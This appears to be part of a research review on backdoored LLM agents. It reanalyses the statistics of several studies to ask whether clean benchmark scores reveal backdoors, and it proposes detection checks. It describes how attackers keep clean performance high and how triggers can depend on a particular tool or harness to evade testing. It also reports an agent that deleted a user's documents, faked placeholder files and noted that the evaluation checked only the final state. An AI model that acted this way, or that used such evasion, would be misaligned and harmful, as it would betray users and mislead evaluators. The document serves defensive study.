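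Small test sets also weaken claims about false triggers. *BadAgent* reports none in any setting, but zero out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%, and zero out of 36 with up to 8%. Yang and colleagues tested each backdoored agent on 200 ordinary shopping tasks and found false triggers in one or two (0.5% to 1%). The tasks that caused false triggers all asked for products closely related to the trigger. The false trigger rate therefore depends on how many such requests the test includes, and could be much higher among customers who often make them.

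The backdoor results in *Agent Security Bench* are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 attempts per model, but they cover only ten tasks, two for each of five agents. The benchmark has 40 attack tools for each agent, so the researchers probably ran each task 40 times, with a different attack tool available each time. Repeating tasks does not reduce the error from the choice of tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 100% to 90.75% with the backdoor, about the drop expected if it started failing one of the ten tasks nearly every time.

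### What the backdoored agent is compared with

Yang and colleagues compared their backdoored agents with a model trained on the original AgentInstruct data and with a control. The control had the same data plus extra harmless trajectories for the requests that the backdoor examples used. This is close to an ideal benign-only control for the version with the most backdoor data, because both models then have the same amount of training. These are the scores for that version, in the experiment where the trigger is in the user's request:

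| Task | Measure | Original data only | Control | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | Success rate | 86% | 80% | 82% |
| Database | Success rate | 28.0% | 28.0% | 23.7% |
| Operating system | Success rate | 11.1% | 15.7% | 11.8% |
| Knowledge graph | F1 (accuracy and completeness of the answers) | 18.0 | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| Mind2Web | Correct steps | 4.5% | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| WebShop without the trigger | Average reward | 58.6 | 61.7 | 60.8 |

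On the household chores, the backdoored agent scored four points lower than the model trained on the original data. The control scored six points lower, so there is no sign that the backdoor caused the drop. Zeng and colleagues list 50 chores in this test set, so the model trained on the original data completed 43, the backdoored agent 41 and the control 40. On the knowledge graph, the backdoored agent's score fell by 5.8 points, but the control's also fell by 3.8.

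The shell tasks gave the opposite result. The backdoored agent scored slightly higher than the first model but 3.8 points lower than the control, so without the control a researcher would have seen a small gain. However, Yang and colleagues trained a second control on slightly different harmless data for their experiment with triggers in the environment's replies. It scored 11.7% on the shell tasks, so the gap between the two controls is as large as the apparent effect of the backdoor.

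On the database tasks, the first model and the control each completed 84 of 300, and the backdoored agent completed 71. If the scores came from separate sets of tasks, the 4.3-point drop would have a standard error of 3.6 points and a p-value of about 0.22. Yang and colleagues don't report the task-by-task results needed for a paired test. If the outcome changed on about a fifth of the tasks, as in the WebArena-Lite runs, the agent would have lost 37 tasks and gained 24, and the paired p-value would be about 0.12. The drop would be significant at the usual 0.05 level only if the outcome changed on no more than 37 of the 300 tasks.

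It is also the lowest of six database scores. The other five backdoored versions in this experiment had less backdoor data and scored between 25.3% and 28.7%. Their scores don't fall steadily as the amount increases, so chance could reasonably explain the low score. Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of backdoor has "some adverse effects" on normal tasks, especially with more backdoor data, and that the kind triggered by the environment does less harm. The data fit that conclusion but are too noisy to establish it.

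Li and colleagues compared their backdoored agents with models fine-tuned on clean data, which is also the right kind of comparison. They tested three models on three kinds of task with two kinds of backdoor, and the backdoored agent scored lower in all 18 cases:

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo: clean → backdoored | Mistral 7B: clean → backdoored | Llama 3 8B: clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 32.5% → 31.6%, 32.1% | 14.7% → 14.1%, 13.7% | 11.9% → 10.4%, 11.1% |
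| Database | 42.1% → 40.1%, 39.7% | 19.6% → 17.4%, 17.7% | 31.9% → 31.1%, 30.4% |
| WebShop | 68.9% → 65.1%, 64.4% | 61.3% → 58.1%, 59.4% | 62.4% → 60.5%, 61.7% |

The drops in clean performance range from 0.4 to 4.5 points and average 1.8. Li and colleagues call them "acceptable", but they don't say what drop would be unacceptable or how many tasks they used. If they tested on a fifth of AgentInstruct, as their description of the data suggests, there were 39 shell tasks, and failing one more task would lower the score by 2.6 points. All six drops on the shell tasks are smaller than that, so the scores must be averages over several runs or come from a larger test.

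No single drop here is convincing, but the pattern across all 18 cases suggests that the backdoor training slightly reduced performance. Each clean score is used in two comparisons, so the 18 cases amount to at most nine independent ones. If the backdoors made no difference, the chance that all nine would go in the same direction is 0.4%. The real chance is somewhat higher because the three models share their test tasks. The drop may have occurred because backdoor examples replaced harmless ones in the training data, which would have left the backdoored agents with fewer examples of normal work to learn from.

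ReAgent may disturb normal work more than the backdoors did. On WebShop it raised false alarms in 12% to 24% of harmless cases. If each alarm stopped the agent until somebody read the explanation, customers would notice the interruptions far more than a drop of two or three points in the success rate. Li and colleagues argue that ReAgent preserves performance because it only monitors the agent, but they don't report task success with it switched on.

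*Agent Security Bench* has no comparable control. Its backdoor consists of worked examples in the prompt, so the backdoored agent has help with planning that the ordinary agent lacks. The researchers suggest this help is why the average score over 13 models rose from 29.5% to 32.2%. A fair comparison would give the ordinary agent the same number of harmless examples.

The average is misleading for another reason. Six of the 13 models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks without the backdoor, so they had almost nothing to lose. Only three completed more than half:

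| Model | Ordinary agent | Backdoored agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 90.75% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 77.75% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.5% | 59% |

All three scored lower with the backdoor, by six points on average. With only ten tasks this could be chance, and models picked for a high first score tend to do a little worse the second time. But Zhang and colleagues conclude from the averages that the backdoor didn't affect the agents' usefulness, and the results for the models that could do the tasks don't support that.

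As a control, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmless data alone. The original model completed at least half of the tasks in every suite, but the control completed none of the 26 in DailyLife. In every attempt there, it omitted the marker that ends its private reasoning, so the harness treated its tool calls as part of the reasoning and didn't run them. On the Workspace suite, the success rate fell from 68% (27 of 40 tasks) to 50% (20 of 40).

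The researchers rightly call the zero an artefact, and they blame the control's training data, which consisted of only eight task templates per suite, repeated with different cities and network addresses. But the backdoored models were trained on a larger and more varied mixture of data, so comparing them with the control can't isolate the backdoor's effect.

### Agents that work only when triggered

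The AgentDyn study also found the clearest losses of clean performance. Several of its backdoored models had an attack success rate of 100% and a false trigger rate of at most 1%, but completed only 0% to 8% of ordinary tasks. Huang and colleagues count six such settings, though their table of individual models shows eight. A paper that reported only attack success and false triggers would make these backdoors look nearly perfect and would miss that the agents could complete few or no ordinary tasks.

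All eight are DailyLife models. At one learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), all five DailyLife models trained with LoRA completed at most one of 26 tasks. The eight models trained in the same way for the other two suites completed between 55% and 88% of their tasks. DailyLife is also the suite where the benign-only control scored zero, so the same formatting failure, rather than the backdoor, may have caused the collapse. Reading a few of the failed trajectories would show whether it did.

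Full fine-tuning usually did less damage, but not always. Two DailyLife models completed 62% and 77% of their tasks when trained at a low learning rate, 0% and 4% at the study's standard rate, and 62% and 38% at a higher one. The researchers trained each model only once at each rate, so an unlucky training run could explain why the standard rate did so much worse than the other two. The attack success and false trigger rates showed no sign of the problem.

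Pooling the results of several models hides such failures. The table of individual models lists five fully fine-tuned DailyLife models, which completed 16, 16, 18, 6 and 6 of the 26 tasks. Together they completed 62 of 130, or 48%, which is only a little below the range of the original model's scores, but two of them completed just 23% each. The study pools models in this way when it summarizes clean performance at each stage, and it concludes that performance stays in the same band from the first backdoor to its removal. This may be true of the average, but a company uses a single model, which could score well below that average.

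Yang and colleagues report a less dramatic case in an appendix. They trained one clean agent and two backdoored agents on a mixture of agent data and ordinary conversations. On 200 ordinary shopping tasks, the clean agent's average reward was 53.4, and the backdoored agents' were 44.3 and 43.6. Because each task's reward is between 0 and 1, the standard error of each difference is at most five points, and probably well below that because all three agents had the same tasks. Both backdoored agents scored more than nine points lower than the clean agent, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

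On MMLU, the general knowledge test, the same agents scored within 0.4 points of the clean agent. A researcher who checked their abilities only with MMLU would have missed the loss on WebShop. The experiment had no control with extra harmless data, so it is unclear whether the backdoor or the additional training caused that loss. The appendix discusses only how well the backdoor still works, not the lower reward.

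### Which claims the data support

The five studies used such different measures that their results can't be averaged or ranked:

| Study | Measure of clean performance | Number of tasks | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *BadAgent* | Share of correct steps | About 20, 36 and 13 (inferred) | Agent before backdoor training | −15.4 to +23.1 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Success rate, F1, correct steps or reward, depending on the task | 50 to 300, and 1,173 steps for Mind2Web | Control with extra harmless data | −4.3 to +2.8 points with the most backdoor data |
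| Zhang and colleagues, *Agent Security Bench* | Share of attempts with all required tool calls | 10, with about 40 attempts each (inferred) | Same model without the backdoored prompt | −9.3 to +14.5 points |
| Li and colleagues | Success rate, but probably reward for WebShop | Not stated | Model fine-tuned on clean data | −4.5 to −0.4 points |
| Huang and colleagues | Success rate | 26, 16 and 40 | Original model, and a flawed benign-only control | Mostly near the original, but some models at 0% to 8% |

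None of the studies fixed an acceptable drop in advance, and none would clearly pass a limit of five points. Yang and colleagues' study is the strongest candidate because it has the best control and the largest sets of tasks. On the database tasks, assuming again that a fifth of them flipped, the lower bound for the change is a drop of 8.6 points, almost a third of the control's success rate. On the household chores, the backdoored agent did slightly better than the control, but with 50 tasks a drop of about eight points is still possible. The data support the claim that these backdoors did not ruin the agent, but not that its performance stayed the same.

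Li and colleagues claim, roughly, that the loss in clean performance is small, and their results support this. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how the agent is used. Mistral 7B's success rate on the database tasks fell by only 2.2 percentage points, from 19.6% to 17.4%, but that means it completed 11% fewer tasks.

*BadAgent* gives only weak evidence for its conclusion that its agents "successfully maintain normal functionality". The step ratio is so lenient and the test sets are so small that the results could look the same even if the agents had lost a good part of their ability to finish tasks. The results of *Agent Security Bench* are even weaker evidence about fine-tuned agents, since its backdoor didn't involve fine-tuning.

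The AgentDyn study reports that full fine-tuning keeps clean performance near that of the original model. This is true of 11 of the 14 models in the table, which scored between 57% and 75%. The other three scored 23%, 23% and 40%. Even for the 11, the test is too coarse to detect small drops reliably. If each task is attempted once and a fifth of the tasks switch between success and failure, an undamaged model has a good chance of passing only if the allowed drop is at least 18 points on the 40 Workspace tasks, 22 on DailyLife and 28 on the 16 banking tasks.

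The four fine-tuning studies also tested their agents only on kinds of agent task that were in the training data. Huang and colleagues scored each newly backdoored model only on the suite its implanted action belonged to, so a model trained to misbehave in banking tasks was not tested on office tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning often harms performance most on kinds of task that were not in the training data. Because these studies did not test such tasks, it is unknown whether backdoored agents suffer similar losses.

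## What a good clean score leaves undetected

An attacker who wants people to use a backdoored agent has reason to keep its clean performance high. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) counts a backdoor as successful only if the model behaves about as it did before the backdoor training when the trigger is absent. The attacker can run the same public benchmarks as the user, then retrain or discard any version that scores badly. We should therefore expect a good clean score from a competent attacker's agent as well as from a harmless one.

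### How much passing changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the value of a clean test as evidence:

odds of a backdoor after a pass = odds before × (chance that a backdoored agent passes / chance that a sound agent passes)

If both kinds of agent pass equally often, the fraction is 1 and the test result changes nothing.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 fine-tuned agents on a public website have a backdoor, and that a company tests them all for an acceptable drop in success rate. Sound agents pass 80% of the time and backdoored ones 76%. Then 7,920 sound agents and 76 backdoored ones pass, so 0.95% of the passing agents have a backdoor, compared with 1% before the test. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often real backdoored agents pass, so it helps to vary that figure:

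| Backdoored agents that pass | Backdoored share of passing agents | Backdoored share of failing agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06% | 4.6% |
| 40% | 0.50% | 2.9% |
| 76% | 0.95% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 1.12% | 0.5% |

Passing a test that nearly all backdoored agents fail would be strong evidence against a backdoor, but few backdoored agents are likely to fail a test that doesn't include the trigger. The last row could arise if attackers check their agents before publishing them and ordinary developers often don't, in which case passing would make a backdoor slightly more likely.

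### What 300 uneventful tasks rule out

A clean run can also provide direct evidence, if somebody checks every trajectory for bad behaviour and finds none. Let p be the chance of bad behaviour on one task. The chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

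The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tasks without misbehavior, the agent could still misbehave on up to 1% of such tasks, or as many as ten times a day if it handles 1,000 requests daily. Lowering that limit to once a day takes 3,000 tasks without misbehavior.

The limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, however many times each task is run. Syros and colleagues tested 12 backdoored models on five everyday tasks in open-source code projects, running each model 20 times per task without the trigger. Eleven models never showed the implanted behaviour. The twelfth showed it in five of its 20 runs on one task, which was to list a project's files and explain the main ones, and in none of its 80 runs on the other four. A tester who had used only those four tasks would have calculated a limit of 3.7% for this model, far below the 25% observed on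 the fifth.

The most important requests missing from the test are those that contain the trigger. If one customer request in 10,000 happens to contain it, a random sample of 300 requests has a 97% chance of including none of them. If the trigger is a meaningless string that only the attacker would insert, no sample of ordinary requests will include it, however large. The 1% limit is still correct for ordinary requests, because the agent behaves well on them.

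### When the backdoored agent scores higher

Some backdoored agents do better on ordinary tasks than agents with harmless training. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, fine-tuned four models for WebShop. They made a backdoored version of each and a benign-only control, and measured how often each completed ordinary shopping tasks:

| Model | Original | Benign-only control | Backdoored |
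|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 38% | 56% | 68% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 18% | 10% |

The paper also gives paired results for AgentLM on 200 tasks. The backdoored version completed 28 tasks that the control failed, and failed only four that the control completed. An exact sign test gives a p-value of about 0.00002, so luck in the test runs is very unlikely to explain the gain.

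The backdoored version may have done better because it trained on extra examples on top of the harmless ones, about 40% more in total if both versions had the same harmless examples. Qiu and colleagues credit the content of the extra examples, some of which show the agent recovering from something unexpected. Their robustness test fits that explanation for one model. When they replaced the shop's first reply with an empty message, the original AgentEvol completed no tasks, the control completed 55%, and the backdoored version completed 78%. A company that compared the three on both ordinary and disrupted tasks would have chosen the backdoored version.

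The pattern was different for the two general-purpose models, which had no earlier WebShop training. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 1% to 10% with backdoor training, but to 18% with harmless training alone.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another agent backdoor that raised task performance, and notes that evaluators may interpret the improvement as successful training.

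### A drop that later training partly repaired

Syros and colleagues found the opposite at first. They implanted backdoors in two small Qwen3.5 models by supervised fine-tuning, then trained the models further by reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. They measured clean performance on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of 100 shell tasks. The figures in brackets leave out runs that timed out:

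| Model and stage | Terminal-Bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% (42.8%) | 42.9% (51.8%) | – |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1% (37.9%) | 38.1% (49.7%) | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 further training steps | 35.6% (58.4%) | 40.9% (51.1%) | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% (51.3%) | 54.3% (59.2%) | – |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8% (50.5%) | 47.4% (56.9%) | 84.1% |
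| 9B, after 22 further training steps | 36.5% (57.8%) | 47.3% (57.9%) | 83.8% |

Clean performance fell on both benchmarks after the backdoor training. If about a fifth of tasks change outcome between runs, as in the WebArena-Lite audit, chance is unlikely to explain the drops on SWE-bench's 500 tasks. It could explain the drops on Terminal-Bench Lite, which has so few tasks.

The further training largely restored the 4B model's clean performance but had almost no effect on the backdoor in either model. Attack success stayed within about two points of its earlier level.

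Syros and colleagues say the further training recovers "most or all" of the lost performance. For the 9B model, this is true only if time-outs are excluded, which inflates the score of a slow agent. When time-outs count as failures, its SWE-bench score didn't recover at all. Its final Terminal-Bench Lite score was 57.8% without time-outs and 36.5% with them, so more than a third of its runs must have timed out. The original model had 23 time-outs on the same benchmark.

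The harness may also have affected the scores. The models learned the backdoor from trajectories recorded in Claude Code, but both benchmarks ran in Terminus 2, as did the reinforcement learning. Some of the initial loss could come from the change of harness, and reinforcement learning in the test harness may explain some of the recovery. The study has no benign-only control, so it can't separate these effects from the backdoor's.

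### Whether a drop points to a backdoor

Syros and colleagues measured performance before and after the backdoor training so that they could attribute any loss to the attack. Their backdoored Qwen3.5-9B fell from 40.9% to 35.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite. Attributing this loss to the attack is doubtful, because harmless fine-tuning has lowered the same model's score on the same benchmark by at least as much. In *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), training on about 16,500 shell-work trajectories lowered the score from 41.9% to 35.5%, and training on a mixture of about 327,000 trajectories lowered it to 31.3%.

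The first of the harmless drops could be noise, since its standard error is about five points. The second is more than twice its standard error. Ivison and colleagues suspect that weak teacher models produced much of the larger set, so a strong student learned from worse examples. The same data raised the score of an older model, Qwen3-8B, from 7.3% to 11.5% with the smaller set and to 16.4% with the larger one. Whether the score rose or fell therefore depended on the starting model, and no backdoor was involved in either case.

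Other harmless training has caused similar losses. Huang and colleagues' benign-only control lost 18 points on office tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, found that fine-tuning on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with its environment, and that adding general instruction data helped. Losses are common but not inevitable, as *NINJA* (2026) showed with models trained to find the code responsible for a reported problem, which largely kept their scores on general reasoning tests.

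Small drops in score are even weaker evidence. *BadEngram* (2026) tested a backdoored question-answering model, not an agent, on 100 ordinary questions. The backdoored model answered 84% correctly and the clean model 87%. Adding the trigger phrase to the questions raised the clean model's score to 90%, even though the phrase had no special meaning for that model. Evidently, an irrelevant phrase can change a score on this test by three points.

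In the example of the 10,000 agents, if backdoored agents pass 76% of the time, 1.2% of the agents that fail have a backdoor. A company that treated every failure as a sign of sabotage would accuse 1,980 honest developers to find 24 dishonest ones. A drop in the score is still a good reason to read the failed trajectories, which may reveal a formatting fault, a slower agent or a more serious problem.

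### What else to look for in a run

Besides a list of passes and failures, a benchmark run gives the evaluator the final state of the environment and the full trajectory. The evaluator can search both for changes or actions the task didn't call for.

The first supplement is a check for unrequested changes. Before the agent starts, the harness records every file in the container with a hash of its contents, and afterwards it lists every file the agent added, changed or deleted. The evaluator ignores differences that the task allows, as with the customer database earlier. ShellBench's safety criteria cover some harm of this kind, but many checkers test little beyond the requested result, and some don't even cover that. When Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review 14,601 draft training tasks, it rated 76.4% as having checkers too weak to ensure that the agent had done the whole task.

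The search has to cover more than the project folder. One of the implanted actions in Syros and colleagues' study changes a settings file in the user's home directory, and the agent can then complete the task normally. Tests of the project's code would pass, but a comparison of the whole container would show the changed file.

Checking only file names can also miss damage. Ivison and colleagues describe an agent with no backdoor that was asked to extract figures from a set of financial documents. It accidentally deleted the originals, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the results table by hand. In its reasoning, it noted that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. The attempt failed, and the benchmark recorded an ordinary failure. Only someone who read the trajectory could see that the agent had destroyed the user's documents and tried to cover it up.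 Comparing hashes of the files' contents would have revealed the replacement, which a list of file names would not show.

Unexpected tool calls are the second thing to look for. They matter most when an action changes no files, such as sending data to an outside server, or when the final answer is right, as with Yang and colleagues' translation agent. The evaluator can list the tools and network addresses that each task plausibly needs and flag everything else. Sound agents will also trigger some flags, because they install packages and open folders they don't need. Running the original model on the same tasks shows how many flags are normal. A rare call that appears in the same form in several unrelated tasks deserves more attention than a slightly higher total number of flags.

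Reading trajectories helps evaluators interpret both kinds of flag and find problems that no rule anticipated. They should include successful runs, because a run in which a backdoor is triggered but the agent still finishes its task counts as a success.

None of the three methods can find behaviour that never occurs in the run. Syros and colleagues' models openly mention the trigger in their written reasoning when they see it, so an attentive reader would notice the backdoor from a single triggered run but would find no mention of the trigger in a thousand clean ones. Huang and colleagues say that a backdoor may be undetectable if testing never includes its trigger conditions.

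Even a test that includes the trigger text could miss the backdoor. Syros and colleagues made versions that respond to the trigger only when the harness offers one particular tool. The 9B version carried out the implanted action in 95% of triggered runs with that tool, and in none without it or in a different harness. Evaluators should therefore run at least some tests in the harness the agent will use, with its full set of tools. These tests could expose a backdoor that depends on a particular tool, but only if they also include the trigger.

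### Why clean tests are still necessary

Clean tests are still necessary. A company needs to know whether an agent can do its job, and most agents that fail a clean test will be unsuitable for reasons unrelated to sabotage.

Clean scores are just as necessary for judging a method of removing backdoors, because a method that destroys the agent also stops the attack. Huang and colleagues tried to remove unknown backdoors by implanting a known one and then training the model to ignore it. In one variant, the original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and clean performance changed by about four points on average. Another of their models, trained at a very high learning rate, had an attack success rate of 0% but also completed 0% of ordinary tasks.

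Clean tests also make an attacker's work harder. The crudest backdoored agents, such as the AgentDyn models that could barely complete any tasks, would fail them, which gives attackers a reason to add a repair stage like the one in Syros and colleagues' study. That stage didn't always succeed. If a company had allowed a drop of five points on SWE-bench Verified, it would have rejected the final 9B model, which scored seven points below the original. The final 4B model scored two points below its original. Assuming again that a fifth of the tasks flipped, the lower bound for its change is a drop of 5.3 points, so it would also have failed, by 0.3 points.
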